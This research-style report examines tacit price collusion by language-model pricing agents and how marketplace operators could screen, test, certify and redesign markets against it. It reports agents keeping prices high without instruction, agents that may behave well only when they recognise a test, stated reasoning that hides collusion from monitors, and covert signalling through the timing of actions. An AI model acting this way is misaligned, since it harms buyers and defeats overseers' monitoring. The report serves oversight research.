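Negotiated prices are also hard to interpret without knowing which models both sides used. In Project Deal, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and for $38 with Haiku. Deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides used Opus. A behavioral screen that looked only at prices might flag collusion when the buyer only had a weaker model.

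### Model output

Markets for model output are much easier to observe. The companies that create AI models often sell access themselves, and other companies, called inference providers, run models for customers. Aggregators such as OpenRouter list many providers and pass each customer's requests to one of them. Only the creator and companies it has contracts with can sell a closed model, but anyone with enough computing power can download an open model and sell its output.

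The number of sellers differs between open and closed models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted 27 inference providers on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 a year later. In late 2025, 14 open models each had at least ten providers, though 137 had only one. Most closed models had a single provider. The number of companies creating closed models stayed at ten from April to December 2025.

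Closed-model prices rarely changed. Demirer and colleagues found a price change in 1.8 percent of weeks for closed models and 5.5 percent for open ones. When they gave heavily used models more weight, the figures were 0.9 and 10.5 percent. Companies that resell a closed model charge almost exactly what its creator charges. A behavioral screen might flag such steady, identical prices as possible collusion, but contracts usually require resellers to charge the same price.

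*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that prices for the same open model can differ between providers by a factor of up to 8.8. The researchers also recorded every provider's price for four models every 15 minutes for a day, through an aggregator's interface that anyone can query for free.

| Model | Providers | Price changes in 24 hours | Changes of cheapest provider |
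|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 14 | 3 |

In one case, a provider undercut the model's own creator, remained the cheapest for ten hours and then lost the lead. Rivals can see such a cut within minutes, which in theory should help them sustain collusion. But prices in the two busier markets look more like ordinary competition. He and colleagues link the activity to the larger number of providers. Those markets were also for newer models, whose sellers may still have been looking for the right price, and one day of data on four models is too little to separate these explanations.

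Public prices don't always show the full amount a customer pays. One creator in the study charges twice as much at peak hours. The aggregator listed the same price all day, but when He and colleagues bought directly from the creator, they paid more at peak times. A rival that relied on the aggregator would have missed these changes.

Quality can also vary between providers of the same model. On a set of math word problems, one provider's version of Llama 3.3 70B got 56 percent right at $1.27 per million tokens, while the cheapest provider's got 96 percent right at $0.21. Prices were higher for faster service but had no stable relationship with accuracy. Two providers with identical prices may therefore differ widely in quality, and a rival can find this out only by testing them.

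### How easily customers switch

Customers may stay with one model even when an aggregator makes switching technically simple. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms in customer records from Microsoft's Azure cloud used only one model in a given month. Most firms that used several sent over 90 percent of their requests to one of them. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from May to September 2025 in which closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. Closed models cost several times as much as open models, which performed about 90 percent as well.

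Lower prices do not seem to make many customers switch models. In *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter usage, models priced 10 percent lower were used only about 0.5 to 0.7 percent more. Better models tend to cost more, so this comparison probably understates how much customers care about price. Demirer and colleagues instead compared providers of the same model from day to day. In their preliminary estimates, a 1 percent price cut raised a provider's sales by slightly more than 1 percent.

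Suppose token sales rise by 1.1 percent for each 1 percent cut in price. A provider that cuts its price by 10 percent would sell about 12 percent more tokens, but its revenue would rise by only 1 percent. Its profit would probably fall, because it would have to pay for the extra computing. High prices could therefore persist in such a market without any collusion. However, customers may respond more over several months than from one day to the next, and providers that undercut each other presumably expect to gain.

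New models also displace old ones quickly in this market. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60 percent of its tokens, and none of them had existed in February. This turnover does little to prevent collusion if prices can change much faster than models do. Closed-model prices probably could change that fast, but they usually don't. If 1.8 percent of them change each week, an average price lasts about a year, while a leading model typically kept its position for only a few months.

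We can't infer how quickly a seller could punish a rival from how often it has changed its prices. A price may stay the same because the seller reacts slowly or because nobody has given it a reason to react.

### Data, computing and machine payments

The x402 protocol lets an agent pay for data, computing or another service one request at a time. When the agent asks for a paid service, the seller's server replies with a price. A rival seller can see that price by sending the same request, without buying anything. To buy the service, the agent signs a payment in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and a company called a facilitator submits it to a blockchain and covers the transaction fee.

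Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, compared the protocol's main catalog with payments on Base, one of the two blockchains that carry most x402 traffic. The supply was much thinner than the catalog suggested:

| Sellers in the x402 catalog on Base, June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings | 25,163 |
| Separate payment addresses | 811 |
| Addresses that had ever received an x402 payment | 624 |
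| Addresses that had earned at least $10 | 249 |

Listing a service costs little, and two automated services had produced 77 percent of the listings. Only about half of the 910 web hosts in the catalog still asked for payment when the researchers contacted them. 249 addresses earned at least $10, but what matters for collusion is how many sellers offered the same service, which can't be determined from that count. Almost all listings had a fixed price per call, which a rival could easily match.

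Base carried 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million between September 2025 and June 2026. Ling and colleagues classified 21 percent of the payments as fictitious and another 64 percent as internal to a group of linked wallets. In one group, a single funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which sent 98 percent of the money back to the funder. Genuine sales could have been anywhere from about $188,000 to $20.3 million.

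Jin and colleagues counted 11.6 million payments on Base over 30 days in mid-2026, averaging 5.5 cents, with 84,314 recipients and 16,892 payers. The ratio of five sellers to every buyer may overstate competition, because one company can own many wallets and the count does not exclude fictitious payments.

Counting each wallet as a separate business can make the facilitator market look less concentrated than it is, because one facilitator can use many wallets. When Ling and colleagues counted the wallets that submit payments this way, they got a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of only 292, far below the 1,800 above which US merger authorities consider a market highly concentrated. But one facilitator handled 64 percent of the payments, and that share alone contributes more than 4,000 to the index when it is calculated by facilitator.

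The public record of payments could help colluding sellers more than investigators. It includes the amount, payer and recipient of each payment, so a seller that knew its rivals' wallets could spot their discounts. Colluding sellers could tell each other which wallets they use, while an investigator would have to work out which wallets belong to which sellers.

The blockchain also does not record what the agent asked for. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the request and the seller's reply happen off the blockchain, so an x402 payment looks like any other authorized transfer in the same currency. An investigator would need logs from the buyer, the seller or the facilitator. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* reports that three facilitators handle most x402 payments, so a few companies may hold much of the missing information.

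### Shared base models

Use of base models is concentrated, but the leaders change often. Google and Anthropic together accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's tokens for most of 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 percent early in the year, and Google's reached just over 40 percent around the middle. DeepSeek briefly reached 20 percent, and xAI then took a substantial share from the leaders. These figures overrepresent programmers and startups, and none of OpenRouter's published use categories covers price-setting.

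Even if a company's models have only a 40 percent share, some competing sellers are likely to have that company in common. If four sellers chose independently and each had a 40 percent chance of using its models, there would be a 52 percent chance that at least two used them. Sellers in the same market need models for similar jobs, so their choices may overlap more. OpenRouter's pages name the 20 largest users of each model, but a small seller's choice may be visible only to OpenRouter and the model's provider.

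Different base models may also behave alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests and measured how similar their answers were in meaning. The average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 71 to 82 percent.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that these percentages lack a good comparison. The original study compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests, but two answers about time will resemble each other even if they contain different ideas. The original study also reported that 25 models' metaphors about time fell into two main groups. The later study found more than two groups for each of the 12 topics it tried.

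*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models' answers with human answers to the same requests and finds the effect generally present across 23 models and 13 languages. The similarity is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Errors are easier to compare because each question has a known right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so differences between developers may matter less as models improve.

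The result depends on which cases researchers count. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also includes cases where only one model is wrong. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, both fail on the same 10, and give the same wrong answer on 6. They agree in 60 percent of the cases where both are wrong, but in only 20 percent of the 30 cases where at least one is. The study also uses other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is, because two models may make the same mistake simply because it is easy to make.

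Shared errors are a direct concern where one agent checks another's work, but they are weaker evidence about how agents set prices. Models that choose similar metaphors or make similar mistakes may still set very different prices, as they did in Lee's experiment.

### No confirmed case in these data

The studies of these live markets contain no confirmed case of language-model agents colluding on prices without being told to, but they measured prices, payments and usage and were not designed to test for collusion. Outside pricing, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that agents from a single developer coordinated in 2026 when they were supposed to work independently.

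Price collusion would be hard to confirm with public data. OpenRouter lists providers' prices but not whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model chose them. To show that collusion emerged without instructions, an investigator would need the agents' prompts and notes, and ideally access to the agents themselves, to test how they respond to a forced price cut. The companies that run the agents have all of these.

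## How a risk screen before launch could work

Before a marketplace operator lets an agent trade, it can demand information that outsiders lack, such as the agent's base model and instructions. It could use this information in two stages. First, the operator would do a structural screen, comparing the planned market with a list of risky features. If the screen flagged the market, the operator would then run the intended agents in a simulated copy of it and see what they charge.

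### The features to check

Each row gives the usual direction of an effect, which other features of the market can change.

| Feature | How to observe it before launch | Direction of risk | Kinds of evidence | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers | Count independent owners that can serve the same buyer | Fewer sellers raise it | Theory, human experiments, simulations; mixed for language models and cartels | A message channel, or models that settle on one price without talking |
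| Price visibility | Check which prices rivals can retrieve | Visible prices usually raise it | Theory, language-model experiments | Programs that use rivals' prices only to find their own best price |
| Detection delay | Time how soon a rival could see and answer a price cut | A short delay raises it | Theory | Noisy information, which can make fast reactions self-defeating |
| Repeated identity | Check whether agents can recognize past rivals | Lasting identities raise it | Theory, simulations | Sanctions that also depend on lasting identities |
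| Message channels | List every route for text, including listings and shared files | Open channels raise it | Cartels, human and language-model experiments | Agents that break their agreements |
| Model mix | Ask each owner for the model, version and settings | Depends on the models | Language-model experiments | Different models that all keep prices high |
| Shared vendor | Ask who sets or recommends each price | A larger share of sellers raises it | Theory, rental data | Clients that ignore the advice |
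| Interface and memory | Read what history each agent receives and how often it acts | Long memory and raw records of rivals' prices raise it | Simulations, language-model experiments | A rival whose high price lifts the agent's own sales |
| Buyer switching | Change one price in a test and count lost sales | Unclear | Theory, usage data | Loyal buyers, who allow high prices without collusion |
| Ranking rule | Read the rule, or stage a price cut | Rewarding price cuts lowers it | Theory, simulations | Sellers that collude anyway, leaving buyers with less choice |
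| Entry | Estimate the time and cost of winning a first customer | Easy entry lowers it | Theory, cartels, simulations | Newcomers that use the same vendor |
| Enforced sanctions | Compare the likely penalty with the gain from colluding | Credible penalties lower it | Language-model experiments | Agents that satisfy the rule without lowering prices |

The evidence is broadest for easy entry and message channels, and thinner for repeated identity. Q-learning sellers colluded less with unfamiliar partners, but language models that had approved each other's work without checking it often started doing so again with a newcomer.

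### Two invented markets

In the first market, four companies sell similar data through an API. The platform publishes their prices and updates them every minute, and all four companies' pricing agents run on the same base model.

In Lee's experiment, four copies of Claude or Gemini captured most of the extra profit available to a cartel, four copies of DeepSeek's model captured much less, and four GPT sellers captured none. Four human sellers who could not talk would probably compete. The screen should flag a market like this, where every seller runs the same model, but the operator can't judge the risk from the shared model without knowing which model it is.

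Publishing prices only once a day would not make the market safe, because in Lee's market a patient seller's price cut would have to stay hidden for years to pay off. The operator should also find out how readily buyers switch sellers over price. If few do, sellers can charge high prices without colluding, and the trial needs a higher competitive benchmark.

In the second market, agents for twelve companies submit sealed bids to supply goods to public bodies. The buyer changes with each contract, and the agents can't message each other. This market looks much safer, because the twelve sellers would have to split any gains from collusion and can't see each other's bids.

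That judgment could change if the buyers publish every bid with the bidder's name, because the agents could then check on each other after each contract. It could also change if the same twelve sellers bid against each other every time, even though the buyers change.

The number of invited bidders also matters. If each buyer invites three of the twelve at random, a particular trio will meet on average once in 220 contracts, which leaves it little chance to learn to collude. But if nine of the twelve get their bids from one vendor, all three bidders would be its clients in 38 percent of contracts, and the vendor could recommend high bids without the risk that an outsider would undercut them. If all twelve bid every time, the three outsiders would always bid against the vendor's clients. Inviting fewer bidders therefore reduces the risk from repeated contact but increases the risk from a shared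 vendor.

If the bids stay secret and the sellers have no common vendor, this market could open without a trial. The operator should screen it again if either condition changes.

### Why a points score misleads

The simplest screen would give each risky feature one point and flag markets with high totals, but it could underrate the risk when all sellers use the same vendor. A market with four sellers and visible prices would get two points, while one with twelve sellers, hidden prices and a shared vendor would get one. In the second market, the vendor can calculate which prices would earn its clients the most, so having many sellers and hidden prices does little to protect buyers.

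Some features can also raise the risk of collusion in one market and lower it in another. Visible prices helped standard learning programs compete but often helped language models keep prices high. Among human sellers, the effect of seeing rivals' actions depended on whether the sellers could talk to each other. A screen that assigns visible prices a fixed number of points would therefore be wrong for some of these markets.

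Even among language models, the effect of hiding rivals' prices depends on the rival. In one market, Bichler and colleagues roughly halved the price index by hiding rivals' prices from two identical agents. In another market, with a cost of 0.10 and a price ceiling of 0.36, they paired an agent that read raw records with one that read summaries. Hiding the rival's price from the agent that read summaries lowered the average market price only from 0.28 to 0.25. Each figure comes from a single run.

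The European Commission's questions about mergers offer a better structure for the screen than adding up risky features. An operator would ask whether the agents could settle on a common high price, whether they could detect and deter price cuts, and whether new sellers or buyers would undermine that price. A market with many risky features could then pass if new sellers can enter freely. However, deterrence may matter less with language models, because some of Lee's Gemini agents kept their prices high even when rivals slightly undercut them.

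### The arithmetic of false alarms

If collusion is rare, even a fairly accurate screen will mostly flag ecosystems that would not collude. Nobody knows how many agent ecosystems would, but suppose for illustration that 5 percent of 1,000 planned ecosystems would collude, and that the screen classifies 80 percent of each kind correctly. It would flag 40 of the 50 that would collude and, by mistake, 190 of the 950 that would not. Only 40 of its 230 flags, or about 17 percent, would be correct.

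A screen that never flagged anything would be right about 95 percent of these ecosystems, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a screen's value. A better measure is how much the result changes the estimated chance of collusion. A flag raises it from 5 to 17 percent, and a clean result lowers it to 1.3 percent. These changes are large enough to decide which ecosystems to examine more closely, but not to justify banning an agent. If collusion would occur in 20 percent of ecosystems, half of the same screen's flags would be correct.

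Suppose a trial is also right 80 percent of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the screen's. Of the 230 flagged ecosystems, it would flag 32 of the 40 real cases and 38 of the 190 false alarms. The share of real cases among the remaining flags would rise to 46 percent. But the two stages together would miss 18 of the 50 colluding ecosystems, compared with 10 for the screen alone.

### Trials in a replica market

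A replica market is a simulation of the planned market with known costs and demand, so the operator can calculate the competitive and monopoly prices. Its agents should have the same instructions, tools, memory and schedule as they will have after launch.

Each agent should first set prices alone. An agent that can't find the most profitable price without rivals may later set prices too high or too low by mistake. When Garra ran this check to choose a model for his experiments, DeepSeek-V3 failed it and the newer DeepSeek-V3.1 passed.

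The agents then trade together, ideally starting near the competitive price. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes such an experiment with two sellers running on a small DeepSeek reasoning model. The sellers opened within 0.05 of the competitive price of 1.47 but charged 1.67 on average over 300 periods, so a high opening price can't explain the result.

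If prices rise, the operator reruns the market with one feature changed, such as the delay before rivals see a new price. Garra used this method to compare the effects of a warning, expected damages and an extra seller. The operator can also force one agent to change its price and watch how its rivals respond.

Because features interact, a screen needs to test them in combination as well as one at a time. Bichler and colleagues recommend tests that vary what agents see of rivals' prices, how much they remember, how often they act, and whether they choose a single price or assign probabilities to several. For six features with two settings each, changing one at a time takes seven setups, including the original. Adding every pair of changes brings the total to 22, and testing every combination brings it to 64. At 20 runs per setup, the operator would need 140, 440 or 1,280 runs.

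A screen with too few runs can make a risky market look safe. If one run in ten would end with high prices, there is a 48 percent chance that seven runs will all look competitive. It takes 29 runs to reduce that chance below 5 percent.

Short runs can mislead too. In one four-seller market run by Bichler and colleagues, early attempts to raise the price failed. From period 74 on, all four agents charged the highest possible price, so a 70-period trial would have missed this.

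Costs vary widely. Garra spent only about $100 on his experiments, while those of Keppo and colleagues took more than 2,000 hours of computing.

### What a trial can miss

A replica leaves out much of a real market, such as limited stock, sellers with many products and buyers who search. *Collusion Risks* argues that simple simulations probably understate collusion, because real markets have predictable seasons and stable groups of competitors, which help sellers coordinate. But real markets also have changing costs and new sellers, which make coordination harder, so a simulation could either understate or overstate collusion.

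Results can also become outdated when a model or its settings change. The instructions that brought GPT-4 sellers close to the monopoly profit had a weaker effect on DeepSeek-V3.1 in Garra's reproduction, where 76 percent of markets ended above the competitive price but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, the market price stayed high when they turned on reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, but one seller's share of the profit rose from about half to 96 percent.

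An agent that recognizes a test may behave well only until launch. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar in emissions tests, as the 2015 scandal revealed. Reid and colleagues suggest running the same test several times and telling the agent different things about the setting, for example that it is being evaluated or that it is in real use. If its behavior changes between runs, the operator has a warning. However, an agent that works out that the market is fake may ignore both statements.

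Examiners could also look for signs in the model's internal activity that it is treating the situation as a test. This would require access that the suppliers of closed models may not give. A small live pilot is harder to mistake for a simulation, but real buyers would bear the cost if the agents colluded.

### Certifying agents

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that reasoning agents should have to pass a behavioral test before they make market decisions. The paper does not design a complete test, but it sets out several conditions:

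- The test markets should stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train agents to pass them.
- Examiners should judge an agent by its prices and profits, not by its instructions or stated reasoning.
- The agent should face copies of itself as well as rivals known to collude or compete.
- A certificate should cover one set of instructions, and changing them or retraining the agent should void it.

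Examiners need to check both prices and profits. When the researchers told their agents to avoid collusion, the collusion index fell from 0.44 to 0.19, but the average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90. The agents priced so badly that both sellers and buyers were worse off. An agent should therefore pass only if its prices are close to the competitive level.

The researchers had good reason not to rely on the agents' stated reasoning. By altering the model's internal activity, they could move the collusion index from 0.01 to 0.78, but a second model that read the agents' reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent throughout. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The model whose reasoning best reflected how it made decisions still charged above the competitive price in both.

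The paper's proposal to presume that all reasoning agents collude goes further than its evidence supports. Most of its experiments used a model with only 7 billion parameters, and instructions against collusion worked better on the much newer GPT-5.4.

A certificate also covers only one agent, while collusion depends on the whole market. In Lee's experiment, markets were far more collusive when Claude shared them with Gemini than with DeepSeek. Examiners can test a Claude agent against several kinds of rival, but not against every rival it may later meet. Firms that let software revise their agents' instructions would also have to renew their certificates often.

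Another objection is that people can legally match their rivals' prices, so AI agents should be allowed to as well. The paper argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people because it is hard to sustain and prove, and that AI agents make it easier to sustain. This argument is weaker for markets with two sellers, where people in laboratory experiments also colluded to some extent without communicating.

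### Redesigning the market

An operator can also try to make collusion harder for agents to learn. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adapts measures used against human cartels. Agents would not see each other's current choices, and would see past choices only after a delay or as averages. Each agent would see a different part of the market and trade under a changing name. Messages would be limited to what the task requires.

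The operator would also keep adding new agents and use a variety of base models. New systems would start in simulations, then move to small live pilots, and expand only after they had resisted collusion in several tests.

Some of these ideas have worked in human markets. According to Idowu and colleagues, the European Commission made container shipping companies stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices. In France, the arrival of a fourth mobile operator in 2012 pushed the three existing operators to launch low-cost brands, which they had previously avoided.

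The evidence from AI agents is less encouraging. The AI sellers in Lee's study already set prices without seeing each other's current prices, but they could see earlier ones, and many still kept prices high. Unequal access to data has increased competition in some markets and reduced it in others. Mixing base models did not reliably increase competition.

Some of the measures also conflict. Changing agents' names makes it harder for them to form partnerships but easier to escape punishment. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could avoid a sanction by releasing a slightly altered agent as a new one. The operator could reduce this problem by hiding agents' identities from rivals while keeping its own permanent record of them.

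Idowu and colleagues also acknowledge that agents that can't send messages may still signal through the timing or order of their actions. They expect no single design to work everywhere, which is another reason to test a change in the replica market first.

Banerjee proposes that the platform reward the first agent to break a collusive arrangement by guaranteeing its revenue if it cuts its price and its rivals retaliate. In theory, every agent then has a reason to cut its price first, prices become competitive, and the platform never has to pay. But agents might learn to take turns colluding and claiming the guarantee.

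### When agents belong to different organizations

Reid and colleagues' August 2026 framework focuses on who has the power to act. It distinguishes systems where one organization controls every agent, systems where several organizations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority.

Unlike most failures the framework covers, collusion usually benefits the firms that deploy the agents, so they have little reason to prevent it unless common rules require them all to. Under the framework, these rules would have firms monitor their agents, share the results with the platform and take part in joint tests. The platform would also look for synchronized price changes and could suspend the agents involved.

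In the framework's example, monitoring the agents' reasoning reveals tacit collusion, and the firms that deployed the agents must inform the marketplace and withdraw them. As a backup, the marketplace watches for matching price increases. If the agents' reasoning is as unreliable a sign of collusion as the experiments suggest, the marketplace would have to rely mostly on this backup. But honest sellers also raise prices together when a shared cost increases, so automatic suspension could punish them for ordinary competition.

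Joint tests also risk showing competitors how each other's pricing agents respond. An independent body could run the tests and keep the detailed results confidential. But in an open environment, there may be nobody with the authority to require a test.

### The costs of acting on a flag

A remedy must help buyers in colluding ecosystems enough to outweigh the harm it does in competitive ones. In the illustrative calculation, the screen flags 190 competitive ecosystems and 40 colluding ones. If the operator changes all of them, the average benefit in a colluding ecosystem must be at least 4.75 times the average harm in a competitive one. After the trial, 38 competitive and 32 colluding ecosystems remain, so the benefit needs to be only about 1.2 times the harm.

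Hiding prices can be expensive for buyers. Suppose four sellers charge $10, $11, $12 and $13 for the same item. A buyer who can see all four prices pays $10. A buyer who has to ask for prices and contacts two sellers at random pays $10.67 on average. Hiding prices would then help buyers only if it lowered prices by more than $0.67. Sellers may also have less reason to cut prices that few buyers see.

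Bichler and colleagues suggest giving pricing agents delayed, averaged or summarized information instead of raw records of rivals' prices. Buyers could still see current prices, but sellers could pose as buyers to see them too. Even without seeing rivals' prices, an agent can learn from its own sales that high prices are profitable.

Closing message channels can prevent agents from arranging deliveries, reporting faults or checking each other's work. In the joint-task game, the limit on message length made the review rule impossible to follow. Forms with fixed fields would preserve some useful communication, although Reid and colleagues point out that two organizations may interpret the same field differently.

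Penalties interfere less with honest agents if the operator can detect misconduct accurately. In tests by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, enforced penalties reduced severe market division far more than a written ban did. However, false alarms would also lead to wrongful fines.

### Who could run the screen and how to validate it

The marketplace operator is best placed to run a screen, because it sets the rules and can require information before entry. But an operator that takes a percentage of sales may profit from high prices. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the people who tune agents should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion, and that outside auditors should review the system. An independent laboratory could run the trials, and a competition authority could require them where it has the legal power.

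Model developers could test their own models in standard markets, but they may not know how customers will connect the models or which rivals the models will face. The results could help an operator choose what to test, but couldn't replace a trial of the finished agents.

To validate the screen, operators would need to record each ecosystem's features before launch and compare the screen's predictions with what happens after launch. They would also need cost and demand data to estimate the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues recommend logging the model version, instructions, information received, memory, recommended prices and any human changes. With these records, investigators could reconstruct an agent's decisions and try to reproduce them.

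Operators should also run trials on a random sample of markets that the screen clears, because if they investigate only flagged markets, they won't learn how often the screen misses collusion. They should check the screen's accuracy on markets that weren't used to design it.

One operator may have too few cases to do this alone. If 5 percent of 100 ecosystems collude, the operator has only five cases of collusion to learn from. A screen that detects 80 percent of cases in the long run would catch three or fewer of those five about a quarter of the time. Operators could pool their records to get a more reliable estimate. Replica markets could provide more cases sooner, but only records from live markets can show whether agents that collude in a trial also collude after launch.
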